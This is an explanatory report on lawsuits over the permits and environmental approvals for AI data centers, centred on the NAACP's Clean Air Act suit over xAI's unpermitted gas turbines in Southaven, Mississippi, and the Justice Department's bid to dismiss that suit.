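# Environmental and permitting lawsuits against AI data centers

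## The approvals an AI data center needs, and how they can be challenged in court

Residents, civil rights groups and conservation groups have sued over AI data centers, the sites where companies train and run AI models. They sue under zoning, environmental-review, air and water laws, most of which predate the AI industry by decades. The defendants are local governments, state agencies, developers and sometimes the AI companies. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a law firm's survey of the American disputes as of August 2026, reports that challenges to local zoning decisions are the most numerous and that much of the litigation is still pending.

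A developer needs several approvals before a data center can run, and different bodies grant them under different laws. The approval that opponents challenge largely determines what they can win in court.

### The sites and the hurry to open them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings with a shared owner or operator and hardware specialized for AI. At the end of November 2026, it tracked 99 of them, with a combined 15,700 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and its AI division xAI. Next were Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The top five sites held about 28 percent of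 the tracked capacity. Frontier compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs the most capable models, is therefore concentrated in a few places, and a single lawsuit can affect a noticeable share of it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW by 2028.

Builders pack an AI data center's chips into cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. The operator then either evaporates water in cooling towers or blows outside air over refrigerated coils. The second method consumes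 far less water. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup. Plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 such generators.

Epoch AI estimates the Abilene site's cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that an AI cloud earns $10 to 12 billion a year for each gigawatt, so a 400 MW site that opens six months early brings in roughly $2 billion more. The risk-analysis firm Occam Edge uses the same range, and its *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* calculates that each month of delay to a 1 GW campus defers $0.7 to 0.9 billion of sales, and about $150 million of contracted revenue for the developer. These figures are revenue, not profit, and a late opening may only postpone it. But the computing power behind frontier models has been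 growing about fivefold a year, so capacity that arrives a year late is worth less to laboratories competing with each other.

### Who grants what

A data center first needs land use approval, which local government controls. Large campuses usually need a rezoning (a decision to change what an owner may build on a piece of land) or a special exception or special use approval, as DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026) explains. An elected council or county board typically votes on a rezoning after published notice and a public hearing. Opponents can argue that the result conflicts with the locality's long-term plan or unfairly favors one parcel, but Gibson Dunn's *Navigating Data Center Development Risks and Emerging Litigation Trends* (2026) describes most land-use litigation as procedural. A challenge can succeed because the notice ran too late or because nobody could read the draft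 ordinance before the hearing. Governments can also impose a moratorium (a temporary ban on approving or building a type of project), such as New York's pause on new data centers.

Some states then require officials to complete an environmental review, a study of the project's effects, before they approve it. The state agency or local government deciding on the project normally conducts the review. The review often begins with a short assessment and moves to a full environmental impact statement only if the expected effects are serious enough. Arnold & Porter's survey includes claims that officials exempted part of a project from review, ignored the power plant that would serve it, or skipped a full statement that the law required.

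Air permits cover the machines that burn fuel, since the computers themselves emit nothing on the spot. The governing program is New Source Review, part of the federal Clean Air Act, which requires a permit before anyone builds a large new source of air pollution. State or local agencies issue most of the permits. Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a report for Congress, sets out three varieties:

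- a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit, for a major source in an area that meets national air quality standards;
- a nonattainment permit, for a major source in an area that fails them;
- a minor source permit, for anything below the major-source threshold.

A facility is a major source if its potential emissions exceed a set threshold. For gas turbines in an area that meets air quality standards, the threshold is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, according to the *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by the civil rights group NAACP in its case over xAI's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers Colossus 2 from a mile away. The law counts what the equipment could emit, even if the owner plans to run it less. An owner can stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable cap, which makes the site what Gibson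 Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* calls a "synthetic minor source".

Most data centers have never come near the threshold. The Congressional Research Service reports that Virginia had over 660 data centers in November 2025 but only 184 New Source Review permits for them, the great majority for backup diesel engines. Turbines that run around the clock can reach the threshold. A major source in an area whose air meets national standards must install best available control technology. The regulator sets the emission limit case by case, based on the greatest reduction achievable after weighing energy use, cost and other effects. For gas turbines this generally means selective catalytic reduction, a chemical treatment of the exhaust that designers often expect to remove over 90 percent of nitrogen oxides. The applicant must also show by computer modeling that the plant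 will not cause the area's air to violate those standards.

States write these requirements into a state implementation plan, which must be at least as strict as the federal rules. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, it becomes enforceable under federal law, so a federal judge can hear a case over a breach of a Mississippi regulation. Larger polluters also need an operating permit under Title V of the same act. Epoch AI gives the threshold as 100 tons a year and notes that gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach it within hours, which in practice limits diesel to emergencies.

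Developers may not "begin actual construction" of a major source of air pollution without an air permit. In May 2026 EPA proposed a new definition of that phrase, Greenberg Traurig reports, as part of a wider effort to let developers build the parts of a site that emit nothing while the permit is pending. A broader exception would reduce how much a dispute over the air permit can delay the buildings.

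A data center needs separate permissions for its water supply and its discharges. A local utility or a state water agency usually decides on supply. A large data center consumes roughly 2 million liters a day, according to a Congressional Research Service figure cited by Arnold & Porter. Discharging pollutants, including muddy runoff from construction, into rivers, lakes or protected wetlands requires a federal Clean Water Act permit, which most states issue on EPA's behalf. Filling a wetland requires another permit, in most states from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Although the public argument is mainly about how much water data centers use, Arnold & Porter find that American suits have tended to concern pollution. In Georgia, for instance, neighbors of one campus gave notice in May 2026 that they would sue over sediment from more than 350 acres of cleared land.

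A grid connection is the last item and often the slowest. The local utility or the transmission operator studies whether the network can carry the load, and no standard federal process governs that study. A company that generates its own power can avoid much of the wait, but it needs the air permits described above and usually a gas pipeline. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites an Occam Edge count of 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would rely mainly on on-site power. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline for the fuel cells at one such campus, Oracle's 2.5 GW Project Jupiter. Axios expected the refusal, which involved no judge, to contribute to a delay of years.

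### Why federal environmental review seldom applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the best-known American review law, binds only federal agencies. It applies to "major federal actions", which Power Magazine describes as those under substantial federal control and responsibility, such as granting permission to build on federal land. A company that builds on its own land with its own money needs a rezoning from a county and an air permit from a state agency, and neither counts as a federal action. Even federal funding does not trigger review if it covers less than half of a qualifying project's capital cost, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's summary of President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025. That leaves projects on federal land and the parts of private projects that need a federal permit, such as a wetland crossing or an interstate gas pipeline.

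In those remaining cases, the Supreme Court has made the review much harder to challenge. Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had produced a 637-page impact statement, but an appeals court faulted it for leaving out the extra drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed 8 to 0 on May 29, 2025. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that courts must defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its study. An agency need not study other projects that are separate in time or place, even foreseeable ones. If a study does fall short, the court need not strike down the approval while the agency fixes the study. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in the Court's opinion that overly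 intrusive review had made data centers, among other projects, scarcer and more expensive.

On that reasoning, an agency that approves only a pipeline could probably leave the data center it supplies out of the study. Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed the law. Perkins Coie read it as mostly a restatement of older precedents, while the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) says it limits both the scope of review and the role of courts. The early record favors the stronger reading. By March 2026, lower courts had vacated only three agency actions since the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). But the ruling interprets a federal statute, and state courts can still read their own review laws more strictly, so opponents of data centers have put more of their effort into state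 courts.

### Suing the officials or suing the polluter

A suit for review of an official approval names the county, city or agency that granted it. The judge decides only whether the officials followed the law, not whether the data center is a good idea. Zoning cases go to state court, where judges tend to presume that an elected board's decision is valid. Challenges to a federal agency go to federal court, where the plaintiff must show that the decision was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Because it is hard to prove that a board acted unreasonably, plaintiffs tend to favor procedural claims, such as a missed publication date, which they can prove with a dated newspaper.

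Virginia law gives opponents 30 days from the vote to contest a rezoning, and California's environmental-review statute gives them 30 days to sue after the agency files notice of its decision. The default limit for suits against federal agencies is six years, though many statutes shorten it. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court* (2026) notes that a plaintiff can also lose for suing before the decision is final (ripeness) or for failing to raise the objection with officials first (exhaustion).

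A citizen suit is a lawsuit in which private people or groups enforce an environmental statute against a polluter. The Clean Air Act allows any person to sue over violations of an emission standard or limitation. For most claims, the plaintiff must notify the operator, the state and EPA at least 60 days before suing, which gives the operator time to comply and the government time to act. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation in court, the citizen suit cannot go ahead. The NAACP sent its notice over the Southaven turbines on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14.

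The plaintiff has the burden of proof here too, but the questions are more factual: whether the equipment emits a regulated pollutant, how much it could emit, and whether the operator had a permit. Liability under the act is strict, so an operator can be liable even if it meant to comply. A state regulator's assurance that no permit was necessary does not settle whether one was required. The NAACP cites earlier cases in which citizen suits went ahead despite such an assurance, and Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* advises companies to treat these assurances as important but not conclusive.

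Every plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake in the case. In federal court this means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling could remedy. An organization can rely on a single member who meets the test, if the case fits the group's purpose and does not require that member to take part individually. People who live close to a source of air pollution can meet the test fairly easily, and the NAACP named members who live less than a mile from the turbines. A general concern about AI or the climate is not enough. A court may also ask whether the statute authorizes the plaintiff to sue, a question called statutory standing. Ireland (2026) reported on November 3, in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, that the court in Mississippi had ruled for the NAACP on that point. Zoning cases follow state rules, which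 usually favor people who own property near the site.

Neighbors can also sue for nuisance under state law, claiming that noise or vibration unreasonably interferes with the use of their homes. Most seek damages, although some ask for a court order to abate the noise. The law firm WilmerHale knew of no data center noise case that had reached summary judgment or trial by July 2026.

### What a court can order, and what stops the building

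An injunction is the most direct way to stop work. A temporary restraining order lasts a short time, while a preliminary injunction applies while the case is being decided. To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts may also require a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Few community groups could afford a bond on projects this expensive, and the NAACP asked the judge to waive it. State courts apply similar tests. In May 2026 a Minnesota county court issued a restraining order that halted construction on a site of more than 100 acres at Pine Island. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) uses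 this example to show why opponents turn to litigation. An injunction stops only the conduct it names, so if it covers the turbines, the company may keep building the data halls beside them, though it may have no power to run them.

When a court voids, or vacates, an approval, it removes the legal basis for building. It may go further and declare a rezoning void ab initio, meaning it never had legal effect. In 2026 a Virginia appeals court invalidated three data center rezonings over faulty notice. Such a ruling normally blocks construction unless a higher court suspends the ruling during an appeal, but it does not forbid the project, since officials can advertise the hearing properly and approve the rezoning again.

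A court can also remand the decision, which means sending it back to officials for more work. The Minnesota Court of Appeals did so on June 8, 2026, after finding that a city had not justified its decision to skip a full impact statement. Construction can continue while officials redo the study if the court leaves the approvals in force, as Seven County allows in federal cases.

Civil penalties do not by themselves stop a project. The Clean Air Act maximum, adjusted for inflation in 2025, is about $124,000 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. Thirty unpermitted turbines, counted as thirty violations, would cost at most $3.7 million a day. Occam Edge estimates that each day a 1 GW campus stands idle defers $23 to 30 million of sales, and about $5 million of the developer's own revenue. A company that expected only a fine might rationally build first and pay later, so the injunction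 is the part of a citizen suit that threatens its schedule.

Courts seldom order an owner to abandon a data center permanently. They revoke an approval or halt an activity, and the owner decides what to do next. A delayed project provides the same capacity at the same site, but later. A redesigned project may have fewer buildings, catalytic controls on its turbines, or air cooling instead of evaporative cooling, and it may lose a little computing capacity or a lot. If the owner cancels the project and gives up the site, the capacity may still be built at another one, which is called displacement. Even a delay is hard to attribute to a lawsuit, because the average custom-built project in Occam Edge's database already runs about ten months late. A three-month injunction against a site that is still waiting for its grid connection may not delay computing at all.

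## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI has twice powered a new data center with gas turbines that had no air permit, first in Memphis, Tennessee, from 2024 and then in Southaven, Mississippi, from 2025. Both times the local regulator accepted that portable turbines did not need a permit. The NAACP fought the turbines in both places. In its citizen suit over Southaven, a federal judge ruled on October 30, 2026, that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, but no court has yet decided whether xAI broke the law. SpaceX acquired xAI early in 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI, though the court papers still use the old name.

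### Memphis, 2024 and 2025

xAI opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in southwest Memphis in 2024, near the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown. The company wanted more electricity than the grid could supply at once, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without a permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the view that portable turbines did not need one if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days.

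The county based its theory on a category in federal air rules called "nonroad engines", which covers portable machines such as construction generators. A nonroad engine does not need a stationary-source permit, but it generally stops counting as nonroad after 12 months in one location. On the county's reading, a company could run a power plant for almost a year before any permit rule applied.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, counted at least 35 turbines in Memphis. That number still appears in coverage of the Mississippi case, including Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), and readers can easily mistake it for a count of the Southaven turbines.

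In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. The permit required best available control technology, which for these turbines meant selective catalytic reduction. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed to the county's air pollution control board. The board dismissed the appeal as moot by 6 votes to 1 on December 15, 2025, according to the chronology in *Wiki/Primary documents*, an online collection about the dispute. Because it found that the appeal could no longer make a practical difference, the board did not rule on the objections.

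The NAACP later cited the Memphis permit as evidence against xAI. The permit covers 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines, and the NAACP points out that xAI installed the same model in Southaven, a few miles away. The Memphis regulator had already decided that such turbines needed a permit and catalytic controls.

### A second power plant, in Mississippi

For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant about a mile away in Mississippi, where a different agency issues the permits. Its subsidiary MZX Tech acquired a property on Stanton Road in Southaven in July 2025. On July 25, an xAI vice president emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about plans for turbines there. The agency replied four days later that the turbines were exempt.

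Construction had begun by August 1. By the end of that month, the site had 18 turbines, and by November all of them were powering the data center. xAI added nine more in December. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 14, concerns these 27 turbines, which can generate at least 495 MW, enough for about 400,000 homes. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case page from Earthjustice, a nonprofit law firm that represents the NAACP.

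xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP gave notice in February 2026, and again after it sued. Reports of the case therefore give very different counts, depending on the date they refer to. Aerial photographs showed 33 turbines on the day of the complaint. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceX adds more turbines as court fight continues*, reported in June that the plaintiffs' lawyers had found 24 more. That makes 57, which matches the figure that Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) takes from the court filings of that month. The fleet had reached 69 by the time the state set dates for its removal, as Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* describes.

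| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | NAACP |
| December 2025 to early March 2026 | 27 | NAACP |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | NAACP |
| June 2026 | 57 | Bot Mutiny |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | Our Tupelo |

The emissions estimates rose as the number of turbines grew. The NAACP's engineering expert calculated that 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source. The estimate for 33 turbines was 2,508 tons, ten times the threshold. By November 2026, the alleged emissions had risen to over 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

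All of these figures are estimates of potential emissions, which the law uses to decide whether a plant is a major source. Actual emissions are probably lower. The NAACP compares its estimate with the 743 tons that the next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area actually emitted, which exaggerates the difference. But xAI's plant would be a major source even if the estimate for 27 turbines were six times too high.

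xAI might have argued that each turbine is a small source of its own, since the average one in the complaint could emit only about 64 tons a year. Federal rules generally add up the emissions of equipment that one owner runs on one site. Mississippi also requires a construction permit for any new stationary source of the main regulated pollutants, large or small, and the NAACP makes a separate claim under that rule.

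### Whether a turbine on a trailer is "mobile"

Mississippi's exemption depended on classifying the turbines as both "mobile" and "temporary." In its July 29 letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), MDEQ called them mobile because each would remain on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and temporary because xAI intended to keep each one on the site for less than 12 months.

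The state implementation plan exempts mobile sources but does not define them, so the NAACP uses the definition in EPA's regulations, under which a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines are not vehicles because they do not move under their own power or carry anything. xAI's exemption therefore depends on whether they are nonroad engines, as Shelby County had assumed the Memphis turbines were.

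Under federal law, an engine is not a nonroad engine if it is subject to a New Source Performance Standard, a national emission limit for one type of new stationary equipment. EPA has such a standard for gas turbines that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, equal to about 3 MW of heat. The turbines in the complaint are far larger, averaging 18 MW of electricity each. If the NAACP's reading of these rules is right, a gas turbine this large cannot be a mobile source, even on a trailer.

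Under EPA's definition, a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while it works, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability", such as a trailer. According to the NAACP, an SMT-130 is 14 feet tall and almost 100 feet long, and it weighs over 200,000 pounds. It says xAI set its turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas lines, water lines and 17 transformers.

The NAACP argues that the Clean Air Act has no exemption for temporary major sources. Mississippi's own rules allow the state to give temporary facilities a permit that is valid at several sites. Such a permit would be pointless if they were exempt.

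The Act requires a major-source permit only once "actual construction" begins, which EPA defines as work "of a permanent nature", so xAI could argue that temporary turbines don't need one. The NAACP answers that the definition lists foundations and underground pipework as examples, and that a company could otherwise avoid permits forever by replacing its turbines every year.

EPA supported the NAACP's reading on January 9, 2026, when it issued a revised performance standard for gas turbines. The agency wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, including portable ones, as stationary sources rather than nonroad engines. This suggests that federal law never contained the loophole that the chronology in *Wiki/Primary documents* describes the rule as closing. The distinction matters because xAI installed its first 27 turbines before the rule came out.

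The rule did not by itself shut down any turbines. As a performance standard, it limits what a turbine may emit. The permit requirement comes from New Source Review, and someone still had to enforce it. Thermal drone footage by the news organization Floodlight, shared by Earthjustice, shows unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the rule.

xAI's answer was that it had asked the responsible regulator first. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued that MDEQ had signed off on the turbines and that Mississippi's air rules allowed them, as Hardiman, in *SpaceX says Mississippi regulators approved turbines*, reported. This is a reasonable argument about the company's good faith, but a weaker one about the meaning of the rules. A federal judge can interpret Mississippi's plan without accepting the state agency's reading.

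### Judge Brown's ruling of October 30, 2026

Judge Debra M. Brown, of the federal district court for northern Mississippi, denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the judge found MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this position did not bind the court.

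The judge also held that the NAACP has statutory standing, which xAI had disputed. In the same opinion, she rejected xAI's constitutional objections to citizen suits. She had already refused, on October 19, to let the Justice Department end the case.

The court has not yet decided liability. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so the judge did not have to find how much the turbines emit or how many violations there were. She can still reconsider the legal question before a final judgment, and an appeals court could reverse her.

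The ruling nevertheless leaves xAI in a weak position. The NAACP argued in July that the company had not seriously disputed the scale of the pollution or the lack of a permit, according to MLex's *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, xAI's defense on liability depended mainly on the exemption that the judge has now rejected.

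### The permit for 41 permanent turbines

xAI never intended to run Colossus 2 on trailers for good. On August 22, 2025, while the first turbines were going up, MZX Tech applied for a permit for a separate, permanent set. The state held a public hearing on February 17, 2026, at which nobody spoke in favor. The Mississippi Permit Board approved the plant unanimously on March 10, and MZX Tech received the permit the next day. It allows 41 turbines with a combined output of about 1.2 GW.

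The permit for the permanent plant is a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit, which the NAACP says the temporary turbines also needed. According to the company's modeling, the permanent plant should emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This is about 0.35 tons per megawatt of capacity, compared with 3.5 tons per megawatt for the 27 turbines in the complaint. This difference fits the NAACP's claim that turbines without pollution controls can emit ten times what they should.

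The new permit does not cover the temporary turbines, and under Mississippi's rules, getting a permit later does not release an owner from liability for having built without one.

The permanent plant also has opponents. On the day of the vote, the NAACP (2026) complained that the state had ignored residents and held the meeting on an election day. On April 9, the NAACP (2026) announced an appeal together with Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition, a Southaven group. The appeal appears to be still pending, and it has not stopped the work. SuperTalk's *SpaceXAI removing temporary turbines from Southaven data center* reports that the company was building the plant under the permit in the summer of 2026.

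This appeal puts more electricity at risk in the long run than the citizen suit does, because the permanent plant is meant to replace the whole temporary fleet. But if the appeal succeeded, the state could correct the permit and reissue it.

The application took less than seven months from filing to approval, and Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for the permanent plant. xAI had on-site power more than a year before then because it used turbines that it considered exempt.

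### Evidence on health

Much of the health evidence in the case concerns the pollutants in general. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the airways, and long-term exposure is associated with heart and lung disease. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone, which can set off asthma attacks, and fine particles, which raise the risk of early death. The NAACP cites an earlier federal decision that found no known safe level of fine-particle pollution. The 27 turbines could emit about 180 tons of fine particles a year and, according to Earthjustice, 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

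One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the plant, reports hearing the turbines indoors and wearing earplugs at night. Two other members, a couple who also live within a mile, have both survived cancer and have heart conditions, and they say they worry about gardening and walking outside. These accounts help establish standing to sue, since a reasonable fear of pollution can be enough, but they do not show that the turbines have made anyone ill. IBTimes' *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports that other residents filed a class action over the noise and vibration in June 2026.

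xAI replies that the air meets federal standards. Officials have designated the Southaven and Memphis area as meeting the limits for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The company told an appeals court in October 2026 that monitoring data and expert modeling show the temporary turbines have not caused violations and will not, Bot Mutiny reports. When the state approved the permanent plant, an MDEQ official also said that no nearby resident would face unhealthy pollution levels, according to Particle News' *Mississippi regulators approve xAI’s 41-turbine gas plant for Southaven data hubs*, a news aggregator.

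The American Lung Association, however, gave both counties an F for ozone in 2026. Both assessments can be correct, because the association grades counties by their number of high-ozone days rather than by the legal test. MZX Tech's modeling of the permanent plant also predicted effects above "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use those levels for screening and set them well below the air quality standards, so exceeding them is a reason for closer study but does not mean the air is unsafe.

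Direct measurements are scarcer. Particle News mentions a University of Tennessee study that linked xAI's earlier turbines to increased air pollution in greater Memphis but did not examine disease. The available evidence therefore supports the claim that the turbines add to health risks in an area that already has an ozone problem, but it does not show how large the added risk is for any one household.

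Liability depends on permits and potential emissions, so the NAACP can win on it without proving that anyone became ill. Health matters more to the preliminary injunction, for which the NAACP must show that irreparable harm is likely. It relies on earlier decisions that treat breathing polluted air as a harm that money cannot repair. xAI uses its air quality evidence mainly to contest the claim of irreparable harm.

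### What a fine would cost

The NAACP asks for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted the plant as one continuing violation, the maximum for a full year would be about $45.4 million. That is about 0.23% of the data center's cost, which SuperTalk reports as $20 billion.

The fine is even smaller relative to potential revenue. Based on SemiAnalysis' figures for AI cloud revenue, 495 MW could support $5 to 6 billion of annual sales if all the power reached the computers. At that rate, the company would take in the $45 million needed to cover the fine in about three days.

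If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. The NAACP's separate claims over the construction permit and the major-source permit could raise the total. However, its major-source claim treats the turbines as a single plant, and the court might do the same when calculating penalties.

Judges often order less than the maximum penalty. The Act requires them to consider the seriousness of the violation, the money the violator saved and its good-faith efforts to comply. MDEQ's letter did not settle the permit question, but it may help xAI because the company can say it relied on the state's written view. That argument will be harder to make for the turbines xAI added after the NAACP's notice and after EPA's rule.

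Even a fine of $1.2 billion a year would be well below the revenue that the early power made possible. An injunction would cut off that power, and xAI could not pay to restore it.

### The request for a preliminary injunction

On May 6, 2026, the NAACP asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop the entire temporary plant until xAI has permits and pollution controls. According to the NAACP, 14 of the 33 turbines, all of the smallest model, had adequate controls for nitrogen oxides in May, and the larger ones did not.

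A hearing seemed close in June. The Justice Department then asked to join the case and have it dismissed, and xAI filed its own motion to dismiss. The NAACP filed its final written arguments on the injunction in July, and the court planned to continue in October. On September 18 the federal government appealed, arguing that the judge had in effect refused to let it join, and asked for a pause. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, denied the pause, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

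Judge Brown's two October rulings removed the main legal obstacles, but neither ruled on the injunction request. On November 22, Earthjustice's list of case updates still showed the October 30 ruling as the latest item. As of early December 2026, the request apparently remains undecided after seven months, and the turbines have run throughout.

xAI told the Fifth Circuit what it thought a shutdown would do. Its chatbot Grok "would effectively cease to function", Bot Mutiny quotes the company as writing, and xAI would lose billions of dollars. It added that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so a shutdown could affect competing laboratories too. The US military also uses Grok, a point that the Justice Department has made central to its own arguments.

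xAI has an obvious interest in making the consequences sound severe, but the size of the fleet makes a large loss plausible. The 27 turbines in the complaint could supply at most 40 percent of the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2's computers. If the later turbines are similar in size, all 69 could produce about 1,260 MW, enough for the whole site. A judge who found the plant unlawful might still give xAI time to install controls or shut the turbines down in stages, since she must weigh hardship on both sides.

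### The effect on computing capacity so far

The suit has brought xAI legal costs and some uncertainty about its power supply, but it has not visibly reduced the company's computing capacity. The temporary plant grew from 27 turbines to 69 while the NAACP was threatening to sue and then suing, and Colossus 2 was still first on Epoch AI's list at the end of November 2026.

xAI is removing the temporary turbines under an agreement with the state. MDEQ's *Agreed Order* of July 30, 2026, sets a retirement date for each one. Removal was due to start in August 2026 and end in July 2027, and xAI said in October that it had removed nearly a dozen. It expects the 1.2 GW permanent plant to replace them. The company wrote in its announcement, "We care deeply about being good neighbors", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceXAI pats itself on the back for removing temporary turbines in Memphis*.

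The lawsuit may have encouraged this agreement, but it is hard to credit the lawsuit because the turbines' time was about to run out anyway. MDEQ's original letter limited each turbine to less than 12 months, and the first ones arrived in August 2025. The agreement is looser than the letter in one respect, since it lets thirteen of the SMT-130 turbines, which have catalytic controls, run beyond the original deadline. Environmental groups objected that the order would allow "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*.

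The agreement does not end the NAACP's case, because it is an administrative order, not a court prosecution. But it makes the injunction less useful each month. Once the last temporary turbine is gone, an injunction will have nothing left to stop, and the dispute over those turbines will be mainly about penalties.

Until then, xAI depends on the permanent plant being finished on schedule. If construction falls behind, the company will have to retire turbines before it has replacements, or ask Mississippi for more time, which the state has already granted once.

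## The Justice Department's attempt to end the xAI suit

On June 15, 2026, the US Justice Department asked Judge Brown to let the United States join the NAACP's case against xAI as a plaintiff, and then to dismiss the whole case over the NAACP's objection. It wanted a dismissal "with prejudice", which would bar the NAACP from filing the same claims again. The department brought no claim against xAI and did not ask the judge to decide whether the turbines needed permits. EELP, an environmental law program at Harvard, reported in *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* that the government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it.

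Judge Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but refused to dismiss the suit. The government has preserved its argument, and some judges on the Fifth Circuit, which would hear an appeal, have expressed similar doubts about citizen suits.

### How the government claimed a right to dismiss

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. xAI had filed neither. It filed a motion to dismiss the same day the government filed its motion, but a motion to dismiss doesn't take away the plaintiff's right to drop the case. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department therefore claimed that it would have an "absolute right" to end the case once it became a plaintiff, and that the judge had no power to review its reasons.

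A plaintiff that uses this rule normally drops only its own claims. The department needed a legal basis in the Clean Air Act or the Constitution to drop the NAACP's claims as well.

The act allows the government to intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". The department argued that this right must include dismissal, because Congress made the government the main enforcer and gave private plaintiffs a secondary role. As evidence, it cited the act's controls on citizen suits, including the 60-day notice and the bar on suits that duplicate a diligent government prosecution. Plaintiffs must also send a copy of the complaint to the government, which can review a proposed settlement before a court approves it.

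The department relied heavily on Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation, a 1987 Supreme Court decision on similar wording in the Clean Water Act. The Court described citizen suits as a supplement to government enforcement. It imagined EPA ordering a polluter to comply and agreeing not to seek penalties, and a private group then suing for those penalties. The Court thought such a suit would undermine EPA's discretion. The department said the xAI suit intruded more on that discretion, because the government wanted no penalty or injunction.

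The department's constitutional argument rests on Article II, which gives the president the executive power and requires him to see that the laws are carried out. The department argued that this power includes deciding which violations not to pursue. Since Clean Air Act penalties go to the US Treasury, it saw the NAACP as trying to use the government's power to punish. It asked the judge to read a right of dismissal into the act so that she could avoid the constitutional question, and did not ask her to strike down the citizen-suit provision.

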